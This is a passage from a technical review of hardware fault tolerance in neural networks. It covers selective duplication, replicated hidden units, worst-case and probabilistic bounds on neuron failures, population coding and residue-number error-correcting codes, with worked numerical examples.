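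| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pruning | 73.15% | 92.85% | 73.20% |
| Accuracy after pruning | 72.38% | 91.96% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional filters removed | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Fully connected neurons removed | 80% | 35% | 15% |
| Parameters left after pruning | 16% | 85% | 83% |
| Speed gain from pruning, with 15% of filters duplicated | 24% | 1% | 4.7% |
| Memory saved compared with the unprotected original | 81.4% | 2.67% | 3.98% |

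The 24% speed gain comes from AlexNet, which had so many unnecessary neurons that the protected version ran 6.06% faster than the unprotected original. The gains for the two VGG networks were small.

Pruned and protected networks also lost less accuracy to faults than protected networks of the original size. This may be partly because the experiments flipped a fixed share of all bits, so a network with a sixth of the parameters had about a sixth of the flips. The smaller size is a real advantage against radiation, which hits a smaller memory less often, but the result doesn't show that each remaining weight tolerates errors better.

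*ESupNNet* (2026) describes earlier work that used the opposite order, triplicating the critical parts of a network and then removing redundant parameters.

### SentinelNN and later work

SentinelNN, open-source software presented in Ahmadilivani's 2025 thesis, automates these steps. It replaces the vulnerability formula with DeepVigor+, an analysis that Ahmadilivani and colleagues developed because fault injection takes too long on modern networks. The software ranks the channels, prunes the least vulnerable ones in each layer, ranks the rest again and copies the most vulnerable. Users choose how many channels to prune and copy. SentinelNN limits the values that ReLU can output, with one limit per layer, instead of checking each channel's range.

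Ahmadilivani tested SentinelNN on VGG-19 and ResNet-20. Pruning 5% of the channels and duplicating 10% left VGG-19 with 99.4% of its original number of parameters and ResNet-20 with 100.7%. Both modified networks lost far less accuracy to flipped bits than the originals. The original VGG-19 lost 70 points at a fault rate of 1 in 2 million, and the original ResNet-20 lost 50 points at 1 in 100,000.

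But pruning reduced accuracy even without faults. VGG-19 fell from 73.87% to 70%, and ResNet-20 from 68.83% to 64.88%. Pruning 10% of the channels reduced them to 69.24% and 63.5%. A device that rarely has faults would give more wrong answers with these versions than with the unprotected network, so the trade makes sense only where faults are common or their consequences are severe. (For VGG-19 with 10% pruning, the thesis gives a smaller network for 20% duplication than for 10%, so those two entries are probably swapped.)

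The group's more recent work doesn't rely on duplicated filters. In *CoG-Guided Weight Correction for Fault-Tolerant Deep Neural Networks*, Parchekani, Nazari and colleagues (2026) repair faulty weights using rules based on the weights' positions within a layer, without retraining the network or changing its structure. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) study how well error-correcting codes in memory protect vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

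*Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes selective copying in hardware. Its chip, Aphelios, has a second, smaller grid of processing elements that recalculates only the most significant output neurons. The chip identifies these neurons by sorting while the network runs, so the selection can change with each input, unlike in SentinelNN, where it is fixed in advance.

### Choosing by vulnerability and cost

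HarDNN also duplicates filters, but only to detect errors. When two copies disagree, it alerts the rest of the system, which has to handle the error. It discards the second copy's output before the next layer, and the comparison can run later so that it doesn't delay the calculation.

Mahmoud and colleagues rank feature maps, the grids of outputs that filters produce, by vulnerability. A map's vulnerability is the probability that an error starts there multiplied by the probability that such an error changes the network's answer. They estimate the first probability from the map's share of the network's multiplications, assuming that ECC protects the memory and that errors arise in the arithmetic.

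Measuring the second factor usually requires many fault injections, because most errors don't change the answer and so provide little information. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measure how much each error changes the cross-entropy loss, which for a correctly labelled image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If an error reduces a network's confidence that a picture shows a car from 83% to 58%, the answer is still "car", but the loss rises from 0.19 to 0.54, which provides information about the map's vulnerability. In the 2021 study, this measure made the analysis 3.2 times faster on average.

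In SqueezeNet, a compact image network, duplicating the maps that account for 90% of the vulnerability added less than 30% to the multiplications, but the 2021 study found that the same coverage added 62% on average. Duplicating every map adds 100%, so selecting maps saved a little over a third of the extra work but missed a tenth of the harmful errors.

In the 2021 study, Mahmoud and colleagues found an approach for int8 networks that takes less computation. Errors rarely change an answer that the network gives with a wide margin, so the method repeats the whole calculation only when the top two classes have similar probabilities. This covered 90% of harmful errors with 17% more multiplications on average. Combining it with selective duplication covered 99.78% with about 48% more multiplications. Like any repetition, this helps mainly against temporary faults.

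### Averaging copies in FT-DeepNets

In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues average the two copies of a filter instead of trying to determine which is right. One version averages the copies' weights and then runs the filter once. The other runs both copies and averages their outputs, so it can also reduce errors that arise in the outputs.

They ranked filters by the sum of their absolute weights, by an estimate of how much each channel affects the training loss, and by the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. All three rankings gave better results than choosing filters at random. In their main case study, an object detector for a car's thermal camera, they used the simple sum of weights. They set 1% of the weights and 1% of the outputs to zero and measured mean average precision, a standard score for object detection that runs from 0 to 1:

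| Protection | Filters duplicated | Precision | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults, no protection | 0% | 0.49 | 119 |
| Faults, no protection | 0% | 0.26 | 119 |
| Averaged weights | 20% | 0.35 | 103 |
| Averaged weights | 50% | 0.36 | 100 |
| Averaged outputs | 20% | 0.32 | 65 |
| Averaged outputs | 50% | 0.37 | 69 |

Averaging the weights of 20% of the filters recovered about 40% of the lost precision and reduced speed by 13%. Averaging outputs with 50% duplication recovered slightly more but reduced speed by 42%.

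Averaging outputs is equivalent to splitting the outgoing weights equally, which halves each error but doubles the number of places where one can occur. It still helps because two small errors usually do less harm than one large one. If each stored copy of a weight w becomes zero with probability 0.01, the expected squared error is 0.01w² without duplication and about 0.005w² with averaging.

For this type of fault, a better rule is to use the nonzero copy of a weight when the other copy is zero, because the nonzero copy must be right. This would leave an error only when both copies fail, for an expected squared error of 0.0001w². Baek and colleagues tested only faults that set values to zero, but say that their approach can be extended to other types. Averaging doesn't depend on the type of fault, but choosing the nonzero copy would fail if a fault turned a correct zero into another number.

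### What two copies can decide

When two copies disagree, at least one must be wrong. Suppose that they output a and b and that exactly one is wrong. The odds that a is the correct value are

P(a) × F(a→b) to P(b) × F(b→a),

where P(a) is the probability that a healthy neuron outputs a, and F(a→b) is the probability that a fault turns a into b. If a and b differ in one bit and flips in both directions are equally likely, the two F terms cancel. The disagreement then gives no clue about which copy is right, and any preference has to come from knowledge of normal values.

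Each correction rule adds an assumption of this kind or accepts some remaining error. The table shows how the rules would handle a neuron whose correct output is 2 and whose normal range is 0 to 5:

| Rule | Assumption | One copy becomes 9 | One copy becomes 4 | One copy becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject values outside the range | errors are very large | 2 | no decision | no decision |
| Keep the smaller value | values that are too small do less harm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
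| Keep the nonzero value | faults produce only zeros | no decision | no decision | 2 |
| Average the copies | half the error is tolerable | 5.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeat the calculation | the fault was temporary | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 2024 correction layer uses the first two rules, so it handles large errors well but accepts a false zero whenever zero is within the normal range. This is a significant weakness because faults in computing circuits often produce zeros. If the same error reaches both copies, they agree, and only the repetition rule can help.

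### Repairing known faults in memristor arrays

The system doesn't have to choose between copies if engineers already know which part is faulty. Engineers can often find this out in analog hardware built from memristors, components that store a weight as an adjustable electrical resistance. In a grid of memristors, voltages on the rows produce currents that add up along the columns, so the grid calculates weighted sums directly. Defects leave some memristors stuck at a fixed resistance, and engineers can locate them by testing the grid before loading the weights.

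A common remedy uses two or more parallel rows of memristors for each row of weights. Their currents add up, so each weight is split between several memristors. If a weight should be 0.5 and one of its two memristors is stuck at 0.2, setting the other to 0.3 gives the right total. This works only if the other memristor can supply the difference. If the first were stuck at 0.8, the other would have to be set to −0.3, which a single resistance can't provide.

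Doubling every row is wasteful when most memristors work. One improvement adds spare neurons only where a row or column has many stuck devices. Another lets different neurons share spare memristors, so two rows of weights might use three physical rows instead of four. In tests, these techniques reduced power overhead by up to 16% and area overhead by up to 25% compared with earlier redundancy methods, without retraining the network. However, the repair has to match the defects of each chip, and a memristor that fails later will cause errors until someone tests the chip again.

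## Replicating hidden units and relying on the sum

Parallel rows of memristors can compensate for a bad device because their currents add up, but engineers have to find the defect first. In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995), Phatak and Koren also relied on addition, but they didn't need to locate the defect. They copied a network's whole hidden layer, the neurons between its inputs and outputs, several times. Each output neuron adds up the contributions of all the copies, so the healthy copies can outweigh a faulty one without a voter or any comparison between copies.

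### How the healthy groups outweigh a fault

Suppose that an output neuron gives its answer by the sign of its weighted sum. For a certain input the sum is I, on the correct side of zero, so I is the margin of the answer. The scheme uses g groups of hidden units, all with the original incoming and outgoing weights, and multiplies the output biases by g. The sum becomes gI, which has the same sign. If a fault in one group then pushes the sum towards the wrong answer by d, the output neuron receives

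gI − d,

and the answer stays correct as long as d is less than gI.

Phatak and Koren considered permanent faults that leave a weight stuck at 0, W or −W, where W is the largest weight magnitude in the network. A weight stuck at 0 acts like a broken connection, and W and −W are the worst values the hardware can hold.

The designer finds the number of groups, g, by testing the original network. For every possible fault and every input, the designer divides the shift d by the margin I, and g must exceed the largest ratio. A big network has too many links to test every one, so Phatak and Koren also tried random samples of links, which gave estimates close to those from full tests.

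The XOR problem, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on, makes a small example. Let every input and hidden output be 1 or −1. Hidden unit A outputs 1 if at least one input is on, and hidden unit B outputs 1 only if both are. The output neuron calculates A − B − 1 and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Every weight and bias in this network can have a magnitude of 1, so W = 1. With one input on, A is 1, B is −1 and the sum is 1. The table shows what happens when the link from A fails in one group:

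| Groups | Sum without faults | Link stuck at 0 | Link stuck at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Two groups are too few because a sum of 0 gives no answer. Three groups also tolerate any other single stuck weight in this network, because no such fault can shift the sum by more than 2.

This is true of the output bias only if the hardware stores a separate copy for each group. With three groups and a single stored bias of −3, the sum for two active inputs is −3. If that bias is stuck at 0, the sum becomes 0. Adding groups doesn't help, because the bias grows with them. The copies also don't protect the output neuron's own adder.

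The outgoing weights also need to stay at full size. Dividing them by g, as in an equal outgoing split, would preserve the output exactly, but a stuck weight could still take the value −W. In the XOR network with three groups, each outgoing weight from A would be 1/3. If one of them stuck at −1, the sum would fall by 4/3, from 1 to −1/3, making the answer wrong. Division helps only if it also reduces the largest value a faulty weight can take, for example through a smaller scale.

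### Why at least three groups are needed

Phatak and Koren proved that complete tolerance of single faults requires at least three groups. Suppose removing some link from the original network changes an answer whose margin is I. The link must have contributed more than I to the correct side. If its weight sticks at the opposite extreme, the link contributes at least as much to the wrong side, because W is no smaller than the weight's original magnitude. The total shift d is then more than 2I. Two groups have a combined margin of only 2I, so the fault makes their answer wrong.

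The argument doesn't depend on the task or the activation function, but it requires at least one link to be indispensable, which is true of any network without spare capacity.

At least three groups are needed, and the exact number depends on the margins. The encoding problem, a standard test at the time, shows how quickly this number can grow. The network receives one of n symbols, passes it through a narrow hidden layer and must recover it at the output. Phatak et al. (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, proved that two hidden units are enough for any number of symbols. The two hidden values place each symbol at a point in a plane, and each output neuron defines a line that separates its own point from all the others.

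More symbols leave less room for these lines. Suppose the points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and an output neuron has a weight V on the first hidden unit and 0 on the second. With four symbols, the margin for its own symbol must be less than V. With eight, the neighbouring points are closer, so the margin must be less than 0.29V. A weight that sticks at −V instead of V shifts the sum by 2V in both cases, so this layout needs at least three groups for four symbols and at least seven for eight.

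Phatak and Koren found that the number of groups needed for complete tolerance depends on the problem and is usually much higher than three. Tchernev, Mulvaney and Phatak (2005), in *Perfect Fault Tolerance of the n-k-n Network*, later derived exact lower bounds for encoders, which depend on network size.

Phatak and Koren found that partial tolerance, the share of single faults that do no harm, was high even in networks without extra copies, but that complete tolerance required substantial redundancy. A single input close to the dividing line can make many copies necessary. If that input's margin is 0.05 and some fault shifts the sum by 1, the network needs 21 groups.

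The first extra copy improved partial tolerance the most. For designers who can accept partial tolerance, Phatak and Tchernev (2002), in *Synthesis of fault tolerant neural networks*, asked what size of network to copy when the total size is fixed. Copying a network somewhat larger than the minimum worked better than copying the smallest possible one or training a single network of the full size with methods meant to increase fault tolerance. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger starting network usually made the result worse.

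### The sum compared with a median

Summing the groups' outputs has the same weakness as averaging them, because one large error can outweigh several correct values. If three groups should each contribute 1 but a fault makes one contribute −9, the total is −7 and the answer is wrong. Summation would need 11 groups to keep the total positive, because the fault shifts it by 10. The median of the three values is still 1, and it would stay 1 however large the error in that one group.

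A majority vote between "yes" and "no" is also a median if the answers are written as 1 and −1. Phatak and Koren concluded that ordinary TMR is the best way to achieve complete fault tolerance in most neural networks.

The mean is more accurate than the median when every copy has a small random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, averaging three copies reduces the variance to 33% of the original, while taking their median reduces it only to about 45%. The sum also needs no extra circuit, because the next neuron calculates it anyway. A median requires a circuit that sorts or compares the values, and that circuit can fail. Summation therefore suits hardware in which errors are frequent but limited in size.

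### Limiting what one unit can contribute

In *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, Clay and Sequin (1991) tried to design networks that limit the output error a fault can cause. They studied networks that approximate a continuous function, where the size of the output matters as well as its sign. A hidden unit stuck at one of the chip's supply voltages can do much more damage than one that outputs zero, because it can add a large signal where there should be none.

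They greatly increased the number of hidden units and limited each unit's contribution to a small fraction of the output. Their units had Gaussian activation functions, which respond strongly near one point in the input space and hardly at all elsewhere. To produce a high peak, they placed several units at the same point and adjusted the gain of the output neuron. If 20 equal units form a peak of 10, for example, each can contribute at most 0.5. One dead unit lowers the peak by 5%, and one stuck at its maximum adds 0.5 in places where the output should be zero.

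ReLU has no maximum output, unlike Gaussian and sigmoid units, so adding more neurons does not limit a floating-point output enlarged by a flipped exponent bit. The int8 format does set a limit, although it may be far above a neuron's usual output.

### Guarantees for the worst case

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, used limits on each neuron's contribution to derive a formula for how many failed neurons a network can tolerate. They distinguish a crashed neuron, which sends 0, from a Byzantine neuron, which may send any value. The term "Byzantine" comes from research on computer networks with unreliable members. If there is no limit on what a neuron can send, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron in its last hidden layer, because a large enough value will ruin any output.

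Their simplest result is for crashes in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε′ when it is healthy and that the application can accept an error of ε. A crash removes at most w, the magnitude of the largest outgoing weight, so the network can tolerate

(ε − ε′)/w

crashed neurons, rounded down. With a healthy error of 0.04, an acceptable error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.01, that is six neurons. The bound is tight in the sense that the worst case can occur: the failed neurons all have the largest weight and output nearly 1, and the lost contributions add to the error the network already had. Many networks have no input that produces this combination, so they may survive more failures than the formula allows.

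An outgoing split increases the number of crashed neurons a network can tolerate, but not the proportion. If an engineer splits every neuron in this example into ten copies, the largest weight falls to 0.001 and the network tolerates 60 crashes instead of six, but it also has ten times as many neurons.

For deeper networks, the bound has to follow each error through the later layers. If a layer has N neurons, f of them faulty, the N − f healthy ones all pass on errors from the layer before. Each error grows by at most the largest weight w into the layer and by K, the steepest slope of the activation function. For the ordinary sigmoid, K = 1/4. For a network with two hidden layers, the largest possible change in the output is

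C·[f₁·K·w₂·(N₂ − f₂)·w₃ + f₂·w₃],

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of faulty neurons in the two layers, w₂ is the largest weight into the second layer, w₃ is the largest weight into the output and C limits the error of a faulty neuron. The network tolerates the faults if this total is no more than ε − ε′. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest value that a neuron can send. It is safer to read it as the largest deviation from the correct value, because a neuron that sends −1 instead of 1 is wrong by 2.

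Suppose that C = 1, K = 1/4, N₂ = 50, w₂ = 0.1 and w₃ = 0.02. One faulty neuron in the second layer can change the output by 0.02, and one in the first layer by 0.025. Every additional layer of the same kind multiplies the bound by 1.25, so a fault ten layers earlier could count for more than nine times as much. The real effect is usually much smaller, because the formula assumes that every weight has the largest value and that no errors cancel. (For computations of unlimited length, the noise in each step has to stay below a threshold and the network has to keep correcting errors.)

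The guarantee requires only the network's weights and layer sizes, not special training or testing combinations of faults. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also use it to bound the effect of rounding by replacing C with the largest rounding error in each layer. Smaller weights improve all these bounds, but the network then needs more neurons to reach the same output.

### Guarantees for random crashes

Hardware rarely fails in the most damaging way possible. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, therefore assumed that each neuron in a layer crashes independently with a small probability p. Let sᵢ be the approximate change in the output if neuron i alone crashes. Then, leaving out small correction terms,

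average error ≈ p·(s₁ + … + sₙ)

variance ≈ p·(s₁² + … + sₙ²).

If the network spreads its work evenly over n neurons, each sᵢ is proportional to 1/n. The variance then falls as 1/n, but the average error stays the same. For example, if an output is the mean of n neurons that should all send 1, and p = 0.001, the average shortfall is 0.001 for any n. The standard deviation is 0.001 with 1,000 neurons and 0.0001 with 100,000. If the output depends on only one of the neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.032, however many unused neurons the network has.

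This helps explain why larger language models were no more resilient than smaller ones in the fault-injection studies. Extra neurons reduce the variation only if the task is divided among them, and the calculation covers neurons that stop producing output, not those that send very large wrong values.

The approximation requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume crash probabilities of up to about one in 1,000 and at least about 100 neurons in each layer. Neighbouring neurons must also compute similar functions, so that a wider network is a finer version of the same one. Copying neurons satisfies this condition directly, but ordinary training may not, so the researchers add penalty terms during training to encourage it.

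In one experiment, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons to read handwritten digits, using different amounts of dropout, a technique that silences random neurons during training. When used to rank pairs of these networks by amount of dropout, the variance formula was wrong for 3.6% of pairs, compared with 31.7% for a variance estimate based on the older kind of worst-case bound. The formula for the average error was wrong for 40.8%, so the variance is the more useful guide for comparing networks.

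To make failures very rare, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run R copies of the whole network and take the median of each output. If each copy has less than a 1/3 chance of exceeding the permitted error, the median's chance of exceeding it falls exponentially as R grows. When only the variance is known, the standard bound on that chance for the mean of R copies falls only as 1/R.

In their test on handwritten digits, they aimed for a failure probability of one in 100,000 and arrived at 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer. Twenty copies are too few if each only just meets the 1/3 condition. If each copy failed independently one time in three, 11 or more would fail together almost 4% of the time. To reach one in 100,000, each copy has to fail no more than about one time in eight. The copies must also fail independently, so a defect in a circuit they share would invalidate the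 guarantee.

### Several copies with a lower threshold

A network can also allow for missing contributions by lowering the threshold that the sum has to reach. Lynch (2024), in *Abstraction in Neural Networks*, proved when this works for a simple spiking network. At each time step, a neuron in this network fires if the total weight arriving from active neurons reaches its threshold, and otherwise stays silent.

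Lynch replaces every neuron with m copies and connects each copy of one neuron to each copy of the next. Each new connection carries 1/m of the original weight, as in an equal outgoing split. If at least a fraction s of each neuron's copies survive, and at least a fraction t of the connections from those survivors to each receiving copy work, the new threshold is s·t times the original.

In a chain of neurons with weights and thresholds of 1, making four copies of each neuron with s = 3/4 and t = 2/3 gives new weights of 1/4 and a new threshold of 1/2. If one copy of a neuron fails and one of the three surviving connections to a copy of the next neuron is broken, two signals still arrive. Their sum is 1/2, which just meets the threshold.

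The lower threshold can cause false alarms in a healthy network. Suppose a neuron should fire when at least two of its three inputs are active. With the same survival fractions, its threshold falls from 2 to 1, so a single active input makes all its copies fire. In a hierarchy of such neurons, one active input at the bottom can make the neuron at the top fire.

Lynch therefore proves two separate guarantees. If a neuron fires in the original network, at least a fraction s of its copies fire in the replicated one. If it stays silent in a fault-free network with the lower thresholds, none of its copies fire. Neither guarantee covers a neuron whose input falls between the two thresholds, but a careful choice of s and t can remove this gap. For example, a neuron that needs four of its five inputs to be active has a threshold of 4. Setting s = 15/16 and t = 14/15 lowers the threshold to 3.5, but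 the neuron still needs four active inputs because no whole number lies between 3.5 and 4. With 32 copies, at least 30 then fire whenever the original neuron does.

The theorems cover only neurons and connections that stop working before the network starts. They don't cover false firing or faults that come and go. The proofs also require non-negative weights, although Lynch's model allows negative weights, which inhibit other neurons. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 0.2 and two active inputs with weights 1 and −1, so it stays silent. With four copies of each neuron and s = 3/4, the threshold falls to 0.15 if no connections fail. Losing one copy of the inhibiting neuron raises the total input from 0 to 0.25, so the copies of the receiving neuron fire when they shouldn't.

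### Population coding in spiking networks

Gleyo and Girau (2026), in *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks*, spread a numerical answer over many output neurons with different roles. They trained spiking networks to predict quantities such as fuel economy or the strength of concrete. In the usual design, which they call direct, the firing rate of one output neuron represents the answer. In a population code, each output neuron has a preferred value and fires most when the answer is close to it.

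If the answer is y, a neuron with preferred value μ should fire at the rate

exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where 1 is the maximum rate and σ sets how widely each neuron responds. The preferred values are evenly spaced over the range of the training data, plus 10% at each end. To read the answer, a decoder looks for the y whose expected rates have the smallest total squared difference from the actual ones. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the errors in the rates are independent, normally distributed and equally large. The simpler winner-take-all method chooses the preferred value of the most active neuron.

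The decoder uses the pattern of the signals as well as their size. Suppose the preferred values are whole numbers, σ = 1 and the correct answer is 3, but the neuron for 8 fires all the time. Winner-take-all will probably choose 8. With least squares, an answer of 3 leaves one signal unexplained, so the squared error is 1. An answer of 8 leaves the whole group of active neurons around 3 unexplained and predicts activity at 7 and 9 that isn't there, so the squared error is about 2.5. The decoder therefore stays close to 3.

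The networks had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and each neuron accumulated its inputs over 25 time steps, with a gradual leak. Gleyo and Girau made a random share of all neurons either dead, so that they never fired, or saturated, so that they fired at every step. They trained each network 25 times and tested each version with 50 random sets of faults. The table gives the average prediction error, as the root mean square, for networks with 50 output neurons in the population code:

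| Data | No faults: direct | No faults: population | 10% dead: direct | 10% dead: population | 10% saturated: direct | 10% saturated: population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 2.14 | 2.11 | 3.15 | 3.00 | 4.36 | 4.10 |
| Building energy | 0.84 | 0.55 | 4.82 | 1.21 | 9.04 | 5.18 |
| House prices | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| Fuel economy | 2.54 | 2.46 | 5.30 | 2.79 | 8.86 | 5.29 |
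| Wine quality | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.11 |

Wine quality gives the clearest comparison because the two designs are almost equally accurate without faults. With 10% of neurons dead, the error rises by 55% in the direct network and by 10% in the population network. For abalone age, the population code has little effect, and for house prices, the direct network is slightly better throughout. Saturated neurons do more harm than dead ones in every row, as Clay and Sequin found 35 years earlier.

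Gleyo and Girau also compared the decoders on the concrete data. Least squares tolerated both kinds of fault better than the direct network did. Winner-take-all tolerated dead neurons reasonably well, but most of its versions did worse than the direct network with saturated neurons. Using 50 output neurons instead of 25 had no clear benefit with least squares, and the best version had 25. The width of each neuron's response mattered more than the number of neurons.

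Part of the advantage probably comes from having more than one output neuron. When 10% of all neurons are faulty, the direct network's only output neuron fails in about one trial in ten, which makes the prediction useless. A direct network with several copies of that neuron would show how much the Gaussian code itself contributes, but Gleyo and Girau didn't test one. For a task with eight inputs, going from one output neuron to 50 increases the number of weights by about 18%. The decoder also runs a small search for every prediction, and Gleyo and Girau assumed in their experiments that it never fails.

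## Encoding a value across residues and grid codes

A residue number system represents a whole number with only a few parts, whereas a population code uses dozens of neurons. The parts are the remainders left after dividing the number by several fixed numbers, called moduli. Unlike the parts of a split value, the remainders don't add up to the original number. Each remainder is small, and a few extra ones let a decoder find and repair errors.

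### Remainders as an error-correcting code

The moduli have to be coprime, meaning no two of them share a factor greater than 1. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 23 is represented by its remainders, (2, 3, 2). Since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, every whole number from 0 to 104 has a different set of remainders, and the Chinese remainder theorem gives a way to recover the number from them.

Adding the moduli 11 and 13 turns 23 into (2, 3, 2, 1, 10). Five remainders could distinguish 15,015 numbers, but the designer still allows only 0 to 104, so most errors lead to a number outside the legal range. Suppose a fault changes the remainder for 5 from 3 to 4. The set (2, 4, 2, 1, 10) belongs to 6,029, so something must be wrong. The decoder then leaves out one remainder at a time and decodes the other four:

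| Remainder left out | Number from the other four | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| for 3 | 1,024 | no |
| for 5 | 23 | yes |
| for 7 | 1,739 | no |
| for 11 | 569 | no |
| for 13 | 254 | no |

Only one result is legal, so the remainder for 5 was wrong and the number is 23.

This always works for a single error because two different legal numbers can share at most two of the five remainders. If they shared three, their difference would be a multiple of the product of those three moduli, which is at least 105. In general, k redundant moduli can detect up to k wrong remainders or correct up to k/2, rounded down, as long as the redundant moduli are no smaller than the others.

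A decoder that corrects every single error can't also detect every double error. The number 44 has the remainders (2, 4, 2, 0, 5). If two faults turn the remainders of 23 into (2, 4, 2, 0, 10), the result differs from those of 44 in only one place, so the decoder will return 44. A third fault could change the last remainder to 5, and then no check would detect the error.

If each remainder is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, three remainders without redundancy give a wrong number about 3% of the time. Five remainders with single-error correction reduce this to about 0.1%.

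### Arithmetic inside the code

Addition and multiplication work on each remainder separately. The calculation 4 × 5 + 3 = 23 shows how:

| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 × 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 × 5 + 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

In the column for 7, for example, 4 × 5 = 20 leaves 6, and 6 + 3 = 9 leaves 2. A neuron's whole weighted sum can therefore stay in the code. No carries pass between the columns, so a faulty multiplier in one column can spoil only that remainder. Unlike ECC, a residue code therefore also covers the arithmetic. (Check neurons, which rely on linear constraints on the weights, do so too, but they keep numbers in ordinary form.)

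The result has to stay within the legal range, which here is 0 to 104. The sum 60 + 60 decodes to 120, which looks like a hardware error, but repeating the calculation gives 120 again. For negative numbers, designers use the upper half of the range, so that 53 to 104 stand for −52 to −1.

Activation functions are harder because no single remainder shows a number's sign or size. The three basic remainders of 23 are (2, 3, 2), and those of −23 are (1, 2, 5). ReLU has to keep 23 and replace −23 with zero, which requires information from all the columns. Rescaling has the same problem. An int8 layer might have to divide 23 by 4 and round the result to 6, but dividing by 4 within each column gives (2, 2, 4). This decodes to 32, because 4 × 32 = 128 leaves 23 when divided by 105. Most designs therefore convert the sum back to an ordinary number, apply the activation function, rescale and encode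 the result again, which leaves the value without the code's protection between decoding and re-encoding.

Residues without redundancy can also make a network more fragile. An error of 1 in an ordinary sum changes it by 1, but in the three-remainder system, changing the first remainder of 23 from 2 to 0 turns the number into 93.

### Analogue accelerators with 6-bit converters

Analogue accelerators calculate weighted sums with electric currents or light, and converters turn the results back into digital numbers. With b-bit inputs and weights and h products in each sum, the full result needs 2b + log₂h − 1 bits, or 18 bits for b = 6 and h = 128. Each additional bit roughly quadruples the energy that an analogue-to-digital converter uses, so designers usually keep only the top bits and lose accuracy.

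In *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks*, Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues (2023) use a separate analogue unit for each modulus instead. For 6-bit numbers they choose the moduli 63, 62, 61 and 59, whose product of about 14 million covers the 18-bit result. Each unit reduces its sum to a remainder before conversion, for example by using the phase of a light wave, which returns to zero after a full cycle. Every remainder fits in six bits. Digital circuits decode the remainders and calculate the activation function in 32-bit floating point (FP32).

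In simulations, 6-bit residue hardware reached at least 99% of FP32 accuracy on five data-centre benchmarks and two small OPT language models. A conventional analogue core needs more than eight bits to do as well. The residue arithmetic is exact, so the remaining loss comes from rounding the inputs and weights to six bits. Training also worked but was more sensitive to precision. ResNet50, trained from scratch, reached 75.8% accuracy in FP32, 75.1% with 6-bit moduli and 59.7% with 5-bit moduli.

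An earlier paper gives more detail on energy. Demirkiran, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Residue Number System for Designing High-Precision Analog Deep Neural Network*, estimate that one b-bit analogue-to-digital conversion takes about 0.1b + 4ᵇ/1,000,000 picojoules (pJ). For sums of 128 products, this formula gives:

| Bits per input | Bits in the full sum | One full-precision conversion | Conversions of all remainders | Ratio |
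|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 270 pJ | 1.6 pJ (4 moduli) | 168 |
| 6 | 18 | 68,700 pJ | 2.4 pJ (4 moduli) | 28,000 |
| 8 | 22 | 17.6 million pJ | 2.6 pJ (3 moduli) | 6.8 million |

The ratios are so large because the comparison is with a converter that captures every bit, which few designers would choose. The residue version uses four times as much converter energy as a 6-bit core that discards the lower bits. The circuits that encode and decode the remainders add at most 0.1 pJ per conversion.

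### Error rates with redundant moduli

Demirkiran and colleagues protect the accelerator against noise by adding redundant moduli, each with its own analogue unit and converters. If recovering a number takes n remainders, the decoder decodes every group of n and compares the answers. It accepts an answer if more than half of the groups give it, and otherwise repeats the calculation.

Requiring a majority is too strict. With three ordinary and two redundant moduli, one wrong remainder spoils six of the ten groups, so the correct answer gets only four votes. The decoder should accept the most common legal answer, which is always the right one if the number of errors is within the correction limit.

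Let p_c be the probability of a correct or correctable result, p_d that of a detected but uncorrectable error, and p_u that of an undetected one. After up to R attempts, the probability of a wrong output is

1 − p_c(1 + p_d + p_d² + … + p_d^(R−1)),

which approaches p_u/(p_u + p_c) as R grows. This assumes that each attempt has new, independent errors, so it doesn't apply to a permanent fault. The published value of p_u is also somewhat optimistic. It includes only errors that land exactly on another legal number, but a correcting decoder also gives a wrong answer if the errors land close to one, as when it turned (2, 4, 2, 0, 10) into 44. The formula for a single attempt isn't affected.

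ResNet50 needs about 29.4 million partial sums for one image, and its accuracy fell below 99% of the FP32 level only when the error probability reached about 4.5 in 100,000, or some 1,300 wrong sums per image. BERT-Large, a language model, tolerated about 4 in 10,000, or more than 140,000 wrong sums per run. In these tests, the team calculated how often errors would remain after decoding and added random noise to the outputs at that rate. The results therefore measure how well the networks tolerate leftover errors, but the decoder's performance was only calculated from formulas.

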